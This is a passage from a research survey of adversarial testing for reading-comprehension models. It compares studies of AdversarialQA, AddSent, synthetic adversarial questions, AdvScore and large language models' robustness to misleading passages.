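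The table gives RoBERTa's average F1, calculated from the published scores. The last column averages twelve datasets from the MRQA shared task, including SQuAD and Natural Questions. "Original" means the 23,100 Natural Questions examples that the researchers used to train the opponents.

| Training questions | AdversarialQA | Twelve MRQA datasets |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 36.8 | 57.5 |
| Adversarial, random | 46.2 | 55.6 |
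| Adversarial, fooled | 45.5 | 51.0 |
| Original + standard | 42.2 | 61.4 |
| Original + random | 49.7 | 60.3 |
| Original + fooled | 50.0 | 55.8 |

Adversarial questions raise RoBERTa's score on AdversarialQA by about 9 points, even though different people wrote the two datasets about different passages. BERT gains only about 1 point from the random set and nothing from the fooled set, but both sets add about 3 points when the original data is included.

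RoBERTa does worse on eleven of the twelve MRQA datasets, all except DROP, when trained on the fooled set rather than on standard questions. When trained on the random set, it does worse on nine. Some losses are large. On TriviaQA, F1 falls from 58.3 with standard questions to 52.5 with the random set and 45.9 with the fooled set.

Models trained on the fooled set score no higher on AdversarialQA than models trained on the random set, and clearly lower elsewhere. Kaushik and colleagues conclude that the process of trying to fool a model matters more than succeeding. Labelling errors may also contribute to the result. If a worker highlights the wrong answer, a model that answers correctly will count as fooled, so keeping only the questions that fooled the model would concentrate these errors. The team had other workers check only about 20 percent of the questions.

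Workers also changed what they asked about. In the development set of questions that fooled BERT, 50 began with "when", compared with 148 in the standard set of the same size. BERT probably answered questions about dates well, so workers learned to avoid them. In the random set, 18 of 100 sampled questions needed numerical reasoning, compared with 7 of 100 in the standard set, which may help explain the gain on DROP. Training a model on questions that exploit another model's weak points gives it fewer examples of the ordinary questions that make up most other datasets.

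These results agree with Bartolo's more than the headline findings suggest. In both studies, training on adversarial questions raised accuracy on adversarial questions and lowered it on ordinary ones. Adding ordinary training data reduced the losses, though some of the loss remained in Kaushik's study. For a team choosing between equal numbers of adversarial and ordinary training questions, Kaushik's randomized study is the better guide, and its results favour ordinary questions unless the model will mainly face adversarial ones.

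### Generating adversarial questions automatically

Having people write adversarial questions is slow and expensive. Collecting the 36,000 questions in AdversarialQA cost about $27,000, including training and checking. *Improving Question Answering Model Robustness with Synthetic Adversarial Data Generation* (Bartolo, Thrush and colleagues, 2021) used those questions to train a generator that writes more of them.

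1. **Choose answers.** A model marks the spans of a SQuAD passage that are likely to be answers to some question, and the program drops those it is unsure about.
2. **Write questions.** BART, a pretrained model that generates text, writes one question for each answer. The team had trained it on AdversarialQA and 10,000 SQuAD questions.
3. **Check the answers.** Six question-answering models answer each question. If at least five agree with the intended answer, the program keeps it. If not, but at least two agree with each other, it substitutes their answer. It discards the remaining questions.

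The last step matters because a generator meant to write hard questions often produces one that doesn't fit its answer. Relabelling worked better than discarding every question that the six models couldn't answer as intended, which would also remove many difficult but valid questions.

The team trained RoBERTa on about 315,000 of these questions, then on SQuAD and AdversarialQA. Another version also used 1.5 million questions about other Wikipedia passages. The last column of the table shows results from a new test in which people tried to fool the trained models.

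| Training data | Against BiDAF | Against BERT | Against RoBERTa | SQuAD | Fooled by people |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD | 64.2 | 43.3 | 26.4 | 90.4 | 20.7% |
| SQuAD + AdversarialQA | 73.9 | 64.8 | 53.1 | 90.2 | 17.6% |
| With synthetic questions | 76.0 | 68.3 | 58.0 | 94.3 | 8.8% |
| With 1.5 million more | 76.2 | 68.9 | 57.8 | 94.3 | 12.3% |

Synthetic questions improved RoBERTa on all three parts of AdversarialQA and on nine of the twelve MRQA datasets. The 4-point gain on SQuAD is less impressive given that the RoBERTa in *Beat the AI* had already reached 93.6 by training on SQuAD alone. The synthetic data also multiplied the number of training questions, so these results don't show how much of the improvement came from the questions being adversarial.

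For the live test, the researchers randomly assigned crowdworkers to one of the four models without telling them which. Workers earned $0.20 per question, plus a $0.50 bonus for each question that fooled the model and passed an expert's check. The percentages average each worker's success rate so a few prolific workers can't dominate the results. They aren't comparable with the 44 percent for RoBERTa in 2020 because workers then had to keep trying until they succeeded.

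How often people fool a model in live testing doesn't closely follow its scores on the fixed test sets. Adding AdversarialQA to the training data doubled the score on the questions written against RoBERTa, but the rate at which people fooled the model fell only from 20.7 to 17.6 percent. Adding synthetic questions then raised that score by just 5 points but halved the rate. The model with the most synthetic data scored slightly higher on two of the three fixed sets than the model with less, but people fooled it more often. A new adversary can look for weaknesses that the old questions don't cover, so a high AdversarialQA score is only partial evidence that a model will be hard to fool.

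### Twenty rounds of collection

One objection to Kaushik's study is that it collected only one round of adversarial questions. Retraining the model on each round's questions and then asking people to beat the new version would force them to keep finding different weaknesses. Wallace, Williams and colleagues (2021) did this for 20 rounds in *Analyzing Dynamic Adversarial Training Data in the Limit*. Their task was language inference rather than question answering, so people wrote statements for the model to check against a paragraph.

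To make so many rounds affordable, Wallace and colleagues used only ten paragraphs. One group of workers wrote statements without a model, a second tried to fool a fixed RoBERTa model, and a third tried to fool a RoBERTa model retrained after every round. Each group wrote 550 statements per round. The researchers then trained models on each group's data and tested them on about 1,000 statements that they and other specialists had written about the same paragraphs without trying to fool a model.

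Ordinary data gave the best results for the first four rounds, but its benefits soon levelled off. After 20 rounds, the model trained on data from the updated opponent reached 84.4 percent accuracy. It made 26 percent fewer errors than the model trained on ordinary data, which implies that the ordinary-data model was about 79 percent accurate. People got 93.2 percent. The adversarial statements were more varied and contained fewer cues that made it possible to guess the label without reading the paragraph.

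Adversarial statements cost about twice as much as ordinary ones because they took longer to write and check. Wallace and colleagues still consider them better value because ordinary data quickly stopped helping.

The advantage didn't extend to other texts. On two outside test sets, models trained on each of the three kinds of data scored about the same, and no better than before the 20 rounds. The experiment gives a reason to expect that many rounds would help a question-answering model on familiar passages, but no reason to expect that they would remove the losses Kaushik found on other datasets. It tests neither prediction directly, and Wallace and colleagues call for similar experiments on question answering.

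### Fairness to the model in the loop

Suppose two models, A and B, each answer 80 percent of questions correctly and make their mistakes independently. On a test made only of questions that A gets wrong, A would score 0 and B would score 80 percent, although they are equally good. If their mistakes were identical, both would score 0. An adversarial test is therefore less unfair to the model it was written to defeat when other models make similar mistakes.

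Bartolo's scores allow a rough estimate. The next table gives F1 for copies of the three models retrained only on SQuAD, not for the exact copies that people tried to beat.

| Model | SQuAD | Against BiDAF | Against BERT | Against RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BiDAF | 70.1 | 21.3 | 17.3 | 16.8 |
| BERT | 86.9 | 60.5 | 35.9 | 28.9 |
| RoBERTa | 86.3 | 64.3 | 43.5 | 26.7 |

On the questions written against BiDAF, which are neutral between BERT and RoBERTa, RoBERTa leads by 3.8 points. Its lead grows to 7.6 on the questions written against BERT and turns into a deficit of 2.2 on those written against RoBERTa. Being the opponent thus costs a model about 4 to 6 points relative to the other, even after retraining. (The cost may be larger for BERT, which averages 29.4 on its own questions in the retraining experiment, not 35.9.)

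That is enough to reverse the order of two close models, but it is small compared with the overall difficulty. BERT scores 86.9 on SQuAD and 28.9 on questions that people wrote to beat RoBERTa. Most of what makes these questions hard therefore affects both models, which isn't surprising because they are closely related. A very different model might share fewer of their weaknesses.

Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*, studied the problem with many more models. They mainly tested adversarial filtering, which removes easy examples from an existing test. A program trains many simple classifiers on the opponent's internal representations and removes the examples that most of them get right. They used each of 18 pretrained models in turn as the opponent, on two language-inference datasets and two multiple-choice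 datasets.

Stronger opponents produced harder tests for nearly all the models, but the models' ranking changed with the opponent. Almost every model ranked lower, often by several places, when the opponent shared its pretrained network. Most models normally score between 80 and 90 percent on MNLI, a language-inference test, but none scored above 45 percent after filtering with the strongest opponent. Chance is about 33 percent, so the scores fell in a narrow range where small differences could change the ranking.

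For the two language-inference datasets, Phang and colleagues also had individual annotators' labels. Annotators had disagreed more often on the examples that survived filtering, especially when the model used for filtering was strong. A test filtered this way may rank models partly by how they handle ambiguous or mislabelled examples.

The evidence is weaker for questions written by people than for filtered ones. Phang and colleagues tested models on AdversarialQA and on the language-inference dataset from *Adversarial NLI* (Nie, Williams and colleagues, 2019). All models did worse on the adversarial questions, and the opponent, the model that the question writers were trying to defeat, did somewhat worse than the others. Stronger models still tended to do better. Phang and colleagues call the evidence inconclusive because they tested only two of the opponents, BERT-large and RoBERTa-large.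 They recommend testing a wide range of models and not using the opponent to measure how hard a dataset is. For the same reason, a trend line between SQuAD and AdversarialQA scores should leave out the original opponents.

Supporters of adversarial collection would instead keep changing the model that questions are written to defeat. Nie and colleagues collected three rounds of data against progressively stronger models and intended the result to challenge future models too. Kiela, Bartolo and colleagues (2021) built Dynabench, a public platform for collecting questions against current models over many rounds. This approach keeps a test from being tied to one old model, but each new round is still selected against some model, and scores from different rounds aren't directly comparable.

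Bowman and Dahl (2021), in *What Will it Take to Fix Benchmarking in Natural Language Understanding?*, reject adversarial test sets more broadly, arguing that they guarantee low scores for current models while obscuring the abilities that a benchmark should measure. AdversarialQA gives this argument some support, because its mix of question types depends on the weaknesses of the model that the writers were trying to defeat. Comparison questions make up 11 percent of the sample written against BiDAF but only 1 percent of the one written against BERT. However, a test of ordinary questions can hide a weakness that people find in 44 percent of attempts. A low adversarial score is misleading mainly when someone reads it as an estimate of accuracy on ordinary questions.

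### Comparing difficulty for people and models

A test can also be hard for everyone, in which case a low score doesn't reveal a weakness specific to models. Sung, Gor and colleagues (2024), in *Is your benchmark truly adversarial?*, propose AdvScore, which measures how much easier a question is for people than for models. It uses item response theory, a method from educational testing that estimates the skill of each test-taker and the difficulty of each question together. The probability that test-taker $i$ answers question $j$ correctly is

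$$p_{ij} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\gamma_j(\beta_i - \theta_j)}}$$

where $\beta_i$ is the test-taker's skill, $\theta_j$ the question's difficulty, and $\gamma_j$ its discriminability, or how sharply the question separates stronger test-takers from weaker ones. If skill equals difficulty, the probability is 50 percent.

The main ingredient of AdvScore is the margin $\mu_j$. To get it, Sung and colleagues average the skills of the people who are above the human average, do the same for the models, and subtract the models' probability of a correct answer from the people's. The full score is

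$$\mathrm{AdvScore}_j = \frac{\mu_j}{1 + \delta_j}\,(1 + \kappa_j)$$

Here $\delta_j$ measures how much the most skilled people differ in their chances of answering correctly. A large difference may mean that the question is ambiguous. The bonus $\kappa_j$ is larger for questions that distinguish better between levels of skill. Sung and colleagues define it as an integral, which simplifies to $1 - e^{-\gamma_j}$ for positive $\gamma_j$.

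For example, suppose a question has difficulty 0.5 and discriminability 2, and the skilled people have an average skill of 1 and the skilled models 0. People answer correctly with probability 0.73 and models with probability 0.27, so the margin is 0.46. With $\delta$ at 0.05 and $\kappa$ at 0.86, the score is about 0.82. A dataset's score is the average over its questions. A negative score means the models do better than the people.

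| Dataset | Task | Margin | AdvScore |
|---|---|---|---|
| AdvQA | Trivia questions | 0.17 | 0.31 |
| TrickMe | Trivia questions | 0.09 | 0.13 |
| FM2 | Checking facts | −0.05 | −0.07 |
| Bamboogle | Two-step general knowledge questions | −0.12 | −0.21 |

These scores use ten models, the newest from 2024. When Sung and colleagues added the models year by year, TrickMe was the most adversarial of the four datasets in 2020, but its score then fell sharply, and FM2 and Bamboogle have had negative scores since 2022. Models can therefore come to outperform people on the same questions that people wrote to defeat models.

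AdvQA's first place deserves some caution because Sung's team created the dataset themselves and gave prizes to the writers whose questions had the highest AdvScores. AdvScore also depends on which people and models take part, since "skilled" only means above the group's average. Its correction for ambiguity lowers scores by about a tenth at most, because the average $\delta$ in these datasets is no higher than 0.11, so people still have to remove badly written questions. AdvScore also requires many human answers, which most datasets lack.

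Sung and colleagues didn't score AdversarialQA, but Bartolo's human scores allow a simpler comparison. After training on SQuAD and all three adversarial sets, RoBERTa scored 4 points below people on the questions written against BiDAF, 12 points below on those written against BERT, and 21 points below on those written against RoBERTa. So the BiDAF questions had already lost most of their ability to separate people from the best model when Bartolo and colleagues published them.

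## Large comparisons of architectures, sizes and training methods

Leaderboard models differ in design, size, pretraining text and training method all at once, so comparing them can't show which of these makes a model robust. Three studies varied these factors more systematically. Awadalla and colleagues tested over 350 models on SQuAD and 15 other question-answering datasets. In *Revisiting Out-of-distribution Robustness in NLP*, Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2023) assembled BOSS, a set of tests that includes AdversarialQA. In *Whispers of Doubt Amidst Echoes of Triumph in NLP Robustness*, Gupta, Rajendhran and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned 19 models and ran them on AddSent and many other tests. The studies covered different kinds of distribution shift, so their results can't simply be combined.

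| Study | Models | Natural shifts | Adversarial shifts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Awadalla and colleagues | Over 350 | 15 datasets | None |
| Yuan and colleagues | T5 in several sizes, larger language models | NewsQA, SearchQA | AdversarialQA |
| Gupta and colleagues | 19 fine-tuned models | NewsQA, Natural Questions and others | AddSent, AddOneSent, reworded questions |

### Architecture and size under natural shifts

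The models in Awadalla's study are all transformers, with 11 million to 175 billion parameters, and have one of three designs. Encoder-only models, such as BERT, represent each word using the words on both sides of it. Decoder-only models, such as GPT-2, read from left to right and predict the next word. Encoder-decoder models, such as T5, use one part of the network to encode the input and another to generate the output. To compare the designs, the researchers gave models of each kind the same type of final layer, which marks where the answer starts and ends, and trained all the models' parameters on SQuAD.

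They then plotted each model's SQuAD F1 against its average F1 on the other datasets, which include product reviews, medical articles, film plots and school textbooks. Models of all three designs fell on the same trend line, so knowing a model's design barely improved predictions based on its SQuAD F1.

Among fine-tuned versions of BERT and GPT-2, effective robustness also had no strong relationship with the number of parameters. A larger model can still do better on new text, but only by about as much as its SQuAD score predicts. This fits the earlier finding by Hendrycks and colleagues that RoBERTa loses less accuracy than BERT when the text changes, because a model with a higher SQuAD score can have a smaller drop while staying on the same trend line.

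The architectures did not share a pretraining corpus, so differences in the text could have hidden differences between the architectures. The two effects would have to cancel out in several model families to produce a single line, which seems unlikely, but only pretraining the architectures on the same text could rule it out. The comparison of sizes mostly avoids this problem because the different sizes of GPT-2 learned from the same text.

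A more important limit is that Awadalla and colleagues tested only natural shifts, with no added distractors. Their study is strong evidence that architecture matters little for reading new kinds of text, but it doesn't show whether the same is true for distractors. Miller's leaderboard results are a reason not to assume so, because the models that resisted distractors best were often not the best on new text.

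### Training methods meant to improve robustness

Awadalla's team also tried two training methods designed for robustness, RXF and FreeLB. Both slightly disturb the numbers that represent each word during training, so that small changes to the input affect the model's answer less. Models trained with them stayed on the trend line, as did models trained with methods that freeze most pretrained parameters and adjust only a few. Some researchers had expected freezing to preserve more of what a model learned in pretraining.

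Yuan and colleagues also tested FreeLB and two changes to the training loss on AdversarialQA. Focal loss gives more weight to examples that are hard for the model, and label smoothing discourages overconfident predictions. The table gives F1 for a T5 model trained on SQuAD with each method.

| Training method | SQuAD | AdversarialQA | NewsQA | SearchQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard fine-tuning | 93.14 | 51.19 | 63.77 | 37.47 |
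| FreeLB | 93.51 | 51.07 | 65.03 | 39.57 |
| Focal loss | 92.97 | 50.64 | 63.96 | 36.03 |
| Label smoothing | 93.32 | 50.93 | 63.97 | 34.51 |

None of the methods raised the AdversarialQA score. FreeLB added 1 to 2 points on the two natural test sets, which is at most a small benefit. In Bartolo's experiments, by comparison, adding adversarial questions to the training data raised RoBERTa's score by 26 points on the hardest part of AdversarialQA.

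This difference makes sense because perturbing a word's representation addresses oversensitivity but doesn't give a model the skills that AdversarialQA's questions require, such as inference across several statements.

### Slow and then fast growth on AdversarialQA

Yuan and colleagues chose the datasets in BOSS partly because models did badly on them. For example, they left out the four test sets that Miller's team collected because their T5 model still scored 89.02 F1 on them. The average drop in BOSS is therefore larger than one should expect from an arbitrary new dataset.

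While selecting datasets, the researchers measured how similar each one's passages are to SQuAD's, using a model that compares the meanings of texts. Of the seven other datasets they considered, AdversarialQA's passages were by far the most similar, scoring 96 out of 100, because they come from SQuAD. The passages in Miller's sets were the least similar, scoring 43. Yet T5 scored 51 on AdversarialQA and 89 on Miller's sets. For these two, how people wrote the questions affected T5's scores far more than the passages did.

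To see how AdversarialQA scores rise with SQuAD scores, the researchers trained T5 models of very different strength. They varied the model's size, the number of training questions, the number of parameters they adjusted and the length of training, then plotted all the results together. The points followed a bent line, with AdversarialQA scores rising more slowly than SQuAD scores up to a turning point and faster after it. NewsQA and SearchQA showed the same pattern, with the mildest bend on NewsQA and the sharpest on SearchQA. The researchers removed outliers by hand before fitting the lines, which may make the bends look cleaner than they are.

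The next table gives some individual scores from the paper's first version (June 2023), which its authors revised that October. The paper calls the standard model T5-base in one place and T5-large in another. T5-3B, which has about 3 billion parameters, is about 13 times as large as T5-base and about 4 times as large as T5-large.

| Model | SQuAD | AdversarialQA | NewsQA | SearchQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
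| T5-3B, fine-tuned on five examples | 57.67 | 23.74 | 26.02 | 15.10 |
| Standard T5, fine-tuned on SQuAD | 93.14 | 51.19 | 63.77 | 37.47 |
| T5-3B, fine-tuned on SQuAD | 94.38 | 57.48 | 66.40 | 34.75 |
| LLaMA-7B, no examples | 58.98 | 30.22 | 40.78 | 45.80 |
| gpt-3.5-turbo, no examples | 81.21 | 50.49 | 47.68 | 64.38 |
| text-davinci-003, no examples | 83.68 | 55.50 | 54.78 | 63.74 |
| text-davinci-003, SQuAD examples in the prompt | 82.33 | 57.58 | 54.79 | 69.55 |

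The fully trained T5-3B scores 1.2 points higher than the standard T5 on SQuAD and 6.3 points higher on AdversarialQA, or about 5 AdversarialQA points for each SQuAD point. These two fully trained models are therefore nearly equal if judged only on SQuAD. Between T5-3B with five training examples and the standard T5, the difference is only 0.8 AdversarialQA points for each SQuAD point.

Yuan and colleagues suggest that models learn shortcuts first and a fuller knowledge of the task later. While a model is learning shortcuts, its SQuAD score rises quickly, but its score on questions that shortcuts can't answer barely changes. Once shortcuts stop raising the SQuAD score, further gains have to come from skills that also help on other datasets.

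Lai's experiments with shortcut questions support the first half of this account but give little support to the second. Yuan and colleagues didn't measure how much the models on either side of the turning point relied on shortcuts. Their account also describes what happens as one model trains, whereas the plot includes both partly trained models and fully trained ones of different sizes.

Part of the bend comes from the choice of scale. If every model lost the same number of probit units, a plot of ordinary scores would curve upwards in the same way. On the probit scale, the two slopes between the three T5 models in the table are 0.6 and 1.6, compared with 0.8 and 5.1 on the ordinary scale. A bend remains, but the steeper slope depends on a SQuAD difference of only 1.2 points between two models, so its exact size is unreliable.

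The way AdversarialQA was collected could also explain the bend. Its questions are ones that BiDAF, BERT or RoBERTa got wrong, so models weaker than these should fail most of them, and scores should start to rise quickly only among stronger models. Something similar may have happened with DROP, whose creators also used BiDAF as an opponent. In Awadalla's study, DROP scores began to rise rapidly once models passed about 70 F1 on SQuAD, where BiDAF scores about 77. That plot used the logit scale, which should already have removed most of the curvature that comes from plotting ordinary scores. But the use of model opponents can't explain why Yuan and colleagues also saw bends on NewsQA, which has questions about CNN articles, and SearchQA, which has questions from the quiz show *Jeopardy!*.

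The steep gain on AdversarialQA isn't a sign of general robustness either, because T5-3B scores 2.7 points lower than the standard T5 on SearchQA.

The same method produced different trends on other tasks. Scores on several language-inference datasets first fell and then rose as the in-distribution score improved. The clearest exception was AdvCivil, a set of toxic and harmless comments to which the researchers had added typos and distracting sentences. Accuracy on AdvCivil fell steadily as accuracy on ordinary comments rose. The researchers attribute this, too, to growing reliance on shortcuts. AdvCivil has only 823 examples and doesn't involve answering questions, but it shows that the upward trend for AddSent doesn't hold for every test with distracting text.

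### Models with little or no training on SQuAD

The models above the line in Awadalla's study had been changed little or not at all by training on SQuAD. Zero-shot models receive only the passage and the question. In-context learning adds one or four solved examples to the prompt but doesn't change the model's parameters. Both groups scored higher on the other datasets than fine-tuned models with the same SQuAD score.

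Among models trained on only 16 to 1,024 SQuAD questions, those with a new final layer for marking the answer stayed close to the ordinary line, while those that kept their original layers and wrote the answer as text were above it. The effective robustness of GPT models trained in the second way fell as the number of training questions grew. Awadalla and colleagues take this as a sign that fine-tuning specialises a model to SQuAD and weakens abilities it had before.

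The same result can be read less favorably, because of a problem that Shi and colleagues found with image models. SQuAD isn't really in-distribution for a model that has never trained on it. Such a model hasn't learned SQuAD's conventions, such as how much of a phrase to include in an answer, and this lowers its SQuAD score more than its other scores.

The absolute scores fit this reading. The best in-context model scored more than 10 points lower than the best fine-tuned model on SQuAD, but did about as well on the 15 other datasets. Accuracy on new text is therefore no reason to prefer the in-context model to the fine-tuned one.

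In-context learning may have been at a disadvantage on long passages, though. The researchers cut every test passage to 200 tokens (words or parts of words) to fit it in the prompt. SearchQA passages average over 600 words, so the cut often removes the answer. This could help explain why most in-context models lost their advantage on SearchQA, but not why zero-shot models lost theirs too, unless the researchers also cut the passages for those models.

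In BOSS, text-davinci-003, an OpenAI model from 2022, is given no examples and scores 9.5 points lower than the standard T5 on SQuAD but 4.3 points higher on the adversarial test, AdversarialQA. LLaMA-7B and the T5-3B trained on five examples are closer on SQuAD, with scores about a point apart, but LLaMA-7B leads by 6.5 points on AdversarialQA, 14.8 on NewsQA and 30.7 on SearchQA.

A straight line through the scores of the T5-3B trained on five examples and the standard T5 gives an estimate of text-davinci-003's effective robustness. At text-davinci-003's SQuAD score of 83.68, the line predicts 44 on AdversarialQA, 54 on NewsQA and 32 on SearchQA. The actual scores are about 12, 1 and 32 points higher. (Drawing the line on the probit scale raises the AdversarialQA gap to about 16 points.) Two models are very little evidence for a trend line, but the gaps differ enough between datasets to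 be informative. On questions about news articles, text-davinci-003 does only about as well as its SQuAD score predicts.

The large advantage on SearchQA probably comes partly from memory, because a language model may be able to answer many quiz questions without the passage. Memory could help on AdversarialQA too, since its passages come from Wikipedia. Yuan and colleagues warn that nobody knows which of these public datasets were in the pretraining data, so some of the language models' scores may be inflated.

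Prompt examples affected adversarial scores much less than training did. Taking the examples from AdversarialQA instead of SQuAD raised the AdversarialQA score by 0.3 points for text-davinci-003 and 3.5 for gpt-3.5-turbo, and lowered it by 0.3 for LLaMA-7B. All these models remained far below people, whose F1 in Bartolo's study averages about 76 across the three parts of the dataset. T5-3B still scored well on AdversarialQA after fine-tuning on SQuAD, reaching 57.48, almost exactly the score of text-davinci-003 with SQuAD examples.

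### Distractors and new text in the same study

Gupta and colleagues wanted to know which robustness tests were still difficult for newer models. They collected the pairs of training and test data used in 177 papers from 2020 to 2022 and kept 101 pairs. They then fine-tuned 19 models from five families, with 60 million to 13 billion parameters, and trained each model three times from different random starting points, except for the largest.

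Fourteen of the pairs no longer showed a robustness problem, because at least one model scored above 90 percent in distribution and lost no more than 3 points under the shift. All fourteen involve classification, such as deciding whether a review is positive, and no reading-comprehension model did as well.

The table shows the best F1 on each test among models that score at least 85 in distribution. Each row may come from a different model, and the gap is the difference between that model's score on the test and its in-distribution score.

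| Test | Best F1 | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| AddSent | 84.1 | 9.7 |
| AddOneSent | 85.0 | 8.8 |
| Questions reworded to mislead | 85.9 | 8.1 |
| Questions reworded without that aim | 92.6 | 1.4 |
| Hard subset of SQuAD | 92.5 | 1.3 |
| NewsQA | 66.6 | 24.9 |
| Natural Questions | 66.5 | 26.4 |
| Quoref | 64.1 | 27.7 |

For these models, some natural shifts lower scores much more than distractors do. The drop from SQuAD to NewsQA is larger than the drop on AddSent, even after subtracting 10 points to account for people also scoring about that much lower on NewsQA than on SQuAD.

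Sugawara's group selected the hard subset of SQuAD partly based on BiDAF's failures, and BiDAF scored 45.2 on it. The best newer model scores 92.5 on the subset, almost the same as on SQuAD as a whole. A model that only matched words would be very unlikely to score that high.

Rewording the questions without intending to mislead lowers the best model's score by just 1.4 points, so these models are no longer very sensitive to wording. Rewording designed to mislead lowers scores by 8.1 points, close to the drop caused by a distractor sentence.

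Gupta and colleagues also turned AddSent into a simpler test. They took the last sentence of each passage, which is the distractor if the passage has one, and asked models trained for this task whether it answers the question. T5-large, the model with the smallest drop, was right on 94.4 percent of ordinary examples and 79.7 percent of those from AddSent. The drop is smaller in the full reading task, perhaps partly because the correct sentence is also present and competes with the distractor.

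### How far the AddSent gap has closed since 2017

The sixteen systems of 2017 fell from an average of 75.4 F1 to 36.4 under AddSent, a drop of 39 points. The best model in Gupta's study falls from 93.8 to 84.1, a drop of 9.7. Some of this improvement simply reflects the higher SQuAD score, because the same probit shift costs a strong model fewer points. On the probit scale, the 2017 systems lost about 1.03 units. The newer model loses

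$$\Phi^{-1}(0.938) - \Phi^{-1}(0.841) \approx 1.54 - 1.00 = 0.54$$

If the 2017 shift still applied, a model scoring 93.8 on SQuAD would score about 69 under AddSent, a drop of 24 or 25 points. The higher SQuAD score therefore accounts for about half of the 29-point reduction in the drop, and the rest comes from better resistance to distractors than the 2017 systems had.

This estimate is rough because it compares the best of many models with an average. The two studies may also have scored AddSent differently. In 2017, counting only the worst distractor for each question put AddSent scores 10 points below AddOneSent scores, but in the newer study the two differ by less than a point. Gupta and colleagues removed the unaltered questions from the released files, which left 2,560 altered examples for AddSent and 787 for AddOneSent. If they then averaged over all of these examples, their AddSent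 score isn't a worst-case score.

AddOneSent allows a fairer comparison because it has only one distractor per question. The next table uses only passages with a distractor. The older scores and the human score were calculated assuming that 787 of the 1,000 questions received one.

| System | SQuAD | One distractor | Probit shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of sixteen systems, 2017 | 75.4 | 38.8 | 0.97 |
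| Mnemonic Reader, best of the sixteen | 78.5 | 49.9 | 0.79 |
| BERT ensemble | 91.5 | 65.1 | 0.98 |
| Best of Gupta's models | 93.8 | 85.0 | 0.50 |
| People | 92.6 | 88.3 | 0.26 |

The shift again falls by about half, from 0.97 to 0.50. Between the best systems of each study, it falls less, from 0.79 to 0.50. The BERT ensemble loses as many probit units as the 2017 average, so the first generation of pretrained models had raised both standard and adversarial accuracy without becoming unusually resistant to distractors. The further improvement came with later models.

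The best of the newer models now beats people on ordinary SQuAD questions by about a point and trails them by about 3 points when a distractor is present. In 2017, the best system trailed people by 33 points on AddOneSent. We can't determine the cause of the improvement from these results, because the newer models are often larger than BERT, were trained on more text and in some cases used different pretraining objectives.

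### Tests of basic skills and small changes

A model can handle AddSent well and still fail at simpler tasks. CheckList, a method other researchers introduced in 2020, tests language models much as programmers test software, with many short examples for each skill. Some tests cover simple cases. Others check that the answer stays the same after a change such as a typo, or that it changes when the meaning does. A made-up example for reading comprehension would be the passage "Anna is taller than Ben" with the question "Who is shorter?"

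Gupta and colleagues ran CheckList on all 19 models after training them on SQuAD and found that high SQuAD scores often came with much lower CheckList scores. Larger models usually did better, but within each family the gains levelled off with plenty of room left for improvement. The researchers give more detail for a related task, deciding whether two questions mean the same thing. Every model was more than 89 percent accurate on the ordinary test for this task, but one scored only 51 percent on CheckList. Sometimes a larger version of a model did at least 10 points worse than a smaller one on a particular skill.

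Contrast sets are groups of examples that differ only slightly but usually have different correct answers. They test overstability directly, because a model that ignores the small difference will get at least one example wrong. The usual measure is consistency, the share of groups in which the model gets every example right.

Gupta and colleagues tested Flan-T5-11B, a model trained to follow written instructions, on contrast sets for several datasets. These did not include SQuAD, but some involve reading a passage, such as BoolQ, which has yes-or-no questions, and Quoref, which requires working out what pronouns and similar expressions refer to. On every dataset, consistency was well below the model's score on the original examples. Consistency had improved a lot on Quoref since the first contrast sets came out in 2020, but not clearly on BoolQ. Asking the model to explain its reasoning before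 answering didn't improve consistency on any dataset.

Consistency is lower than accuracy partly because it requires a model to get every example in a group right. A model that gets 90 percent of examples right, with independent errors, gets all four examples in a group right only 66 percent of the time ($0.9^4$). A gap between consistency and accuracy therefore doesn't prove that the model uses shortcuts. Accuracy on the altered examples alone avoids this problem. On BoolQ's contrast set, the best fine-tuned model scores 79.3, about 10 points below its score on ordinary BoolQ questions.

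### Attacks that change the correct answer

Gupta and colleagues also found that popular attacks often change the correct label along with the text. They examined five programs that change words or letters until a classifier makes a mistake. Researchers normally count every such mistake as a successful attack, but the new measure counts it only if the correct label hasn't changed and a separate detector doesn't recognise the text as altered.

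On a language-inference test, the TextFooler attack succeeded against GPT-2 XL, the largest GPT-2, 94.9 percent of the time by the old measure and 6 percent by the new one. That example exaggerates how weak the attacks are, because the detector was trained on TextFooler's output. But regardless of the detector, three of the five attacks changed the correct label of about 40 percent of the inference examples they altered. This share is approximate, because GPT-4 was used to identify the changed labels, and its judgments matched a human judge's on 80 to 84 percent of the inference examples compared.

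Crowdworkers checked AddSent's distractors, so those distractors are less likely to change the correct answer. Changed answers therefore can't explain much of the accuracy drop on AddSent, for either the 2017 models or the newer ones.

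## Large language models reading passages with misleading text

People now often use general language models that were not fine-tuned on SQuAD to answer questions about a passage. The model receives an instruction, the passage and the question, and generates a free-form answer. The passage often comes from a search system, which can retrieve misleading text even without an attacker.

### Scores on the older adversarial tests

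A search of research papers found no AddSent, AddOneSent or AdversarialQA scores for any general language model released in 2025 or 2026, though developers may have run these tests without publishing the results. The only AddSent scores it found from 2026 are Roy Choudhury and Rajasingh's for ELECTRA, a much smaller model that they fine-tuned on SQuAD and in some cases on AddSent too.

The closest result comes from *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta's technical report on models with 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters. It compares the models' SQuAD scores with their scores on Jia and Liang's adversarial questions and on Dynabench SQuAD, a set of questions that people wrote to defeat models. The adversarial scores were "substantially lower" for both the pretrained models and the assistants trained from them. The report plots these scores but doesn't discuss individual values.

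The same models lost accuracy on the adversarial reading tests but not on PAWS, where a model judges whether two sentences that share most of their words mean the same thing. They could evidently tell apart sentences that look alike, at least when that was the whole task.

Published AdversarialQA scores come from older models such as text-davinci-003, which scored 55.5 F1 in 2023 with no examples in its prompt. Wu, Schlegel and Batista-Navarro (2025) tested newer models in *Pay Attention to Real World Perturbations!* but published only relative changes in score. They replaced each passage with another version from Wikipedia's edit history, gave the models no solved examples, and counted an answer as correct if it contained an accepted answer. On each of AdversarialQA's three parts, thirteen models lost an average of between 11 and 13 percent of their score. Without the original scores, we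 can't tell how far these models are from human performance.

### What to compare an adversarial score with

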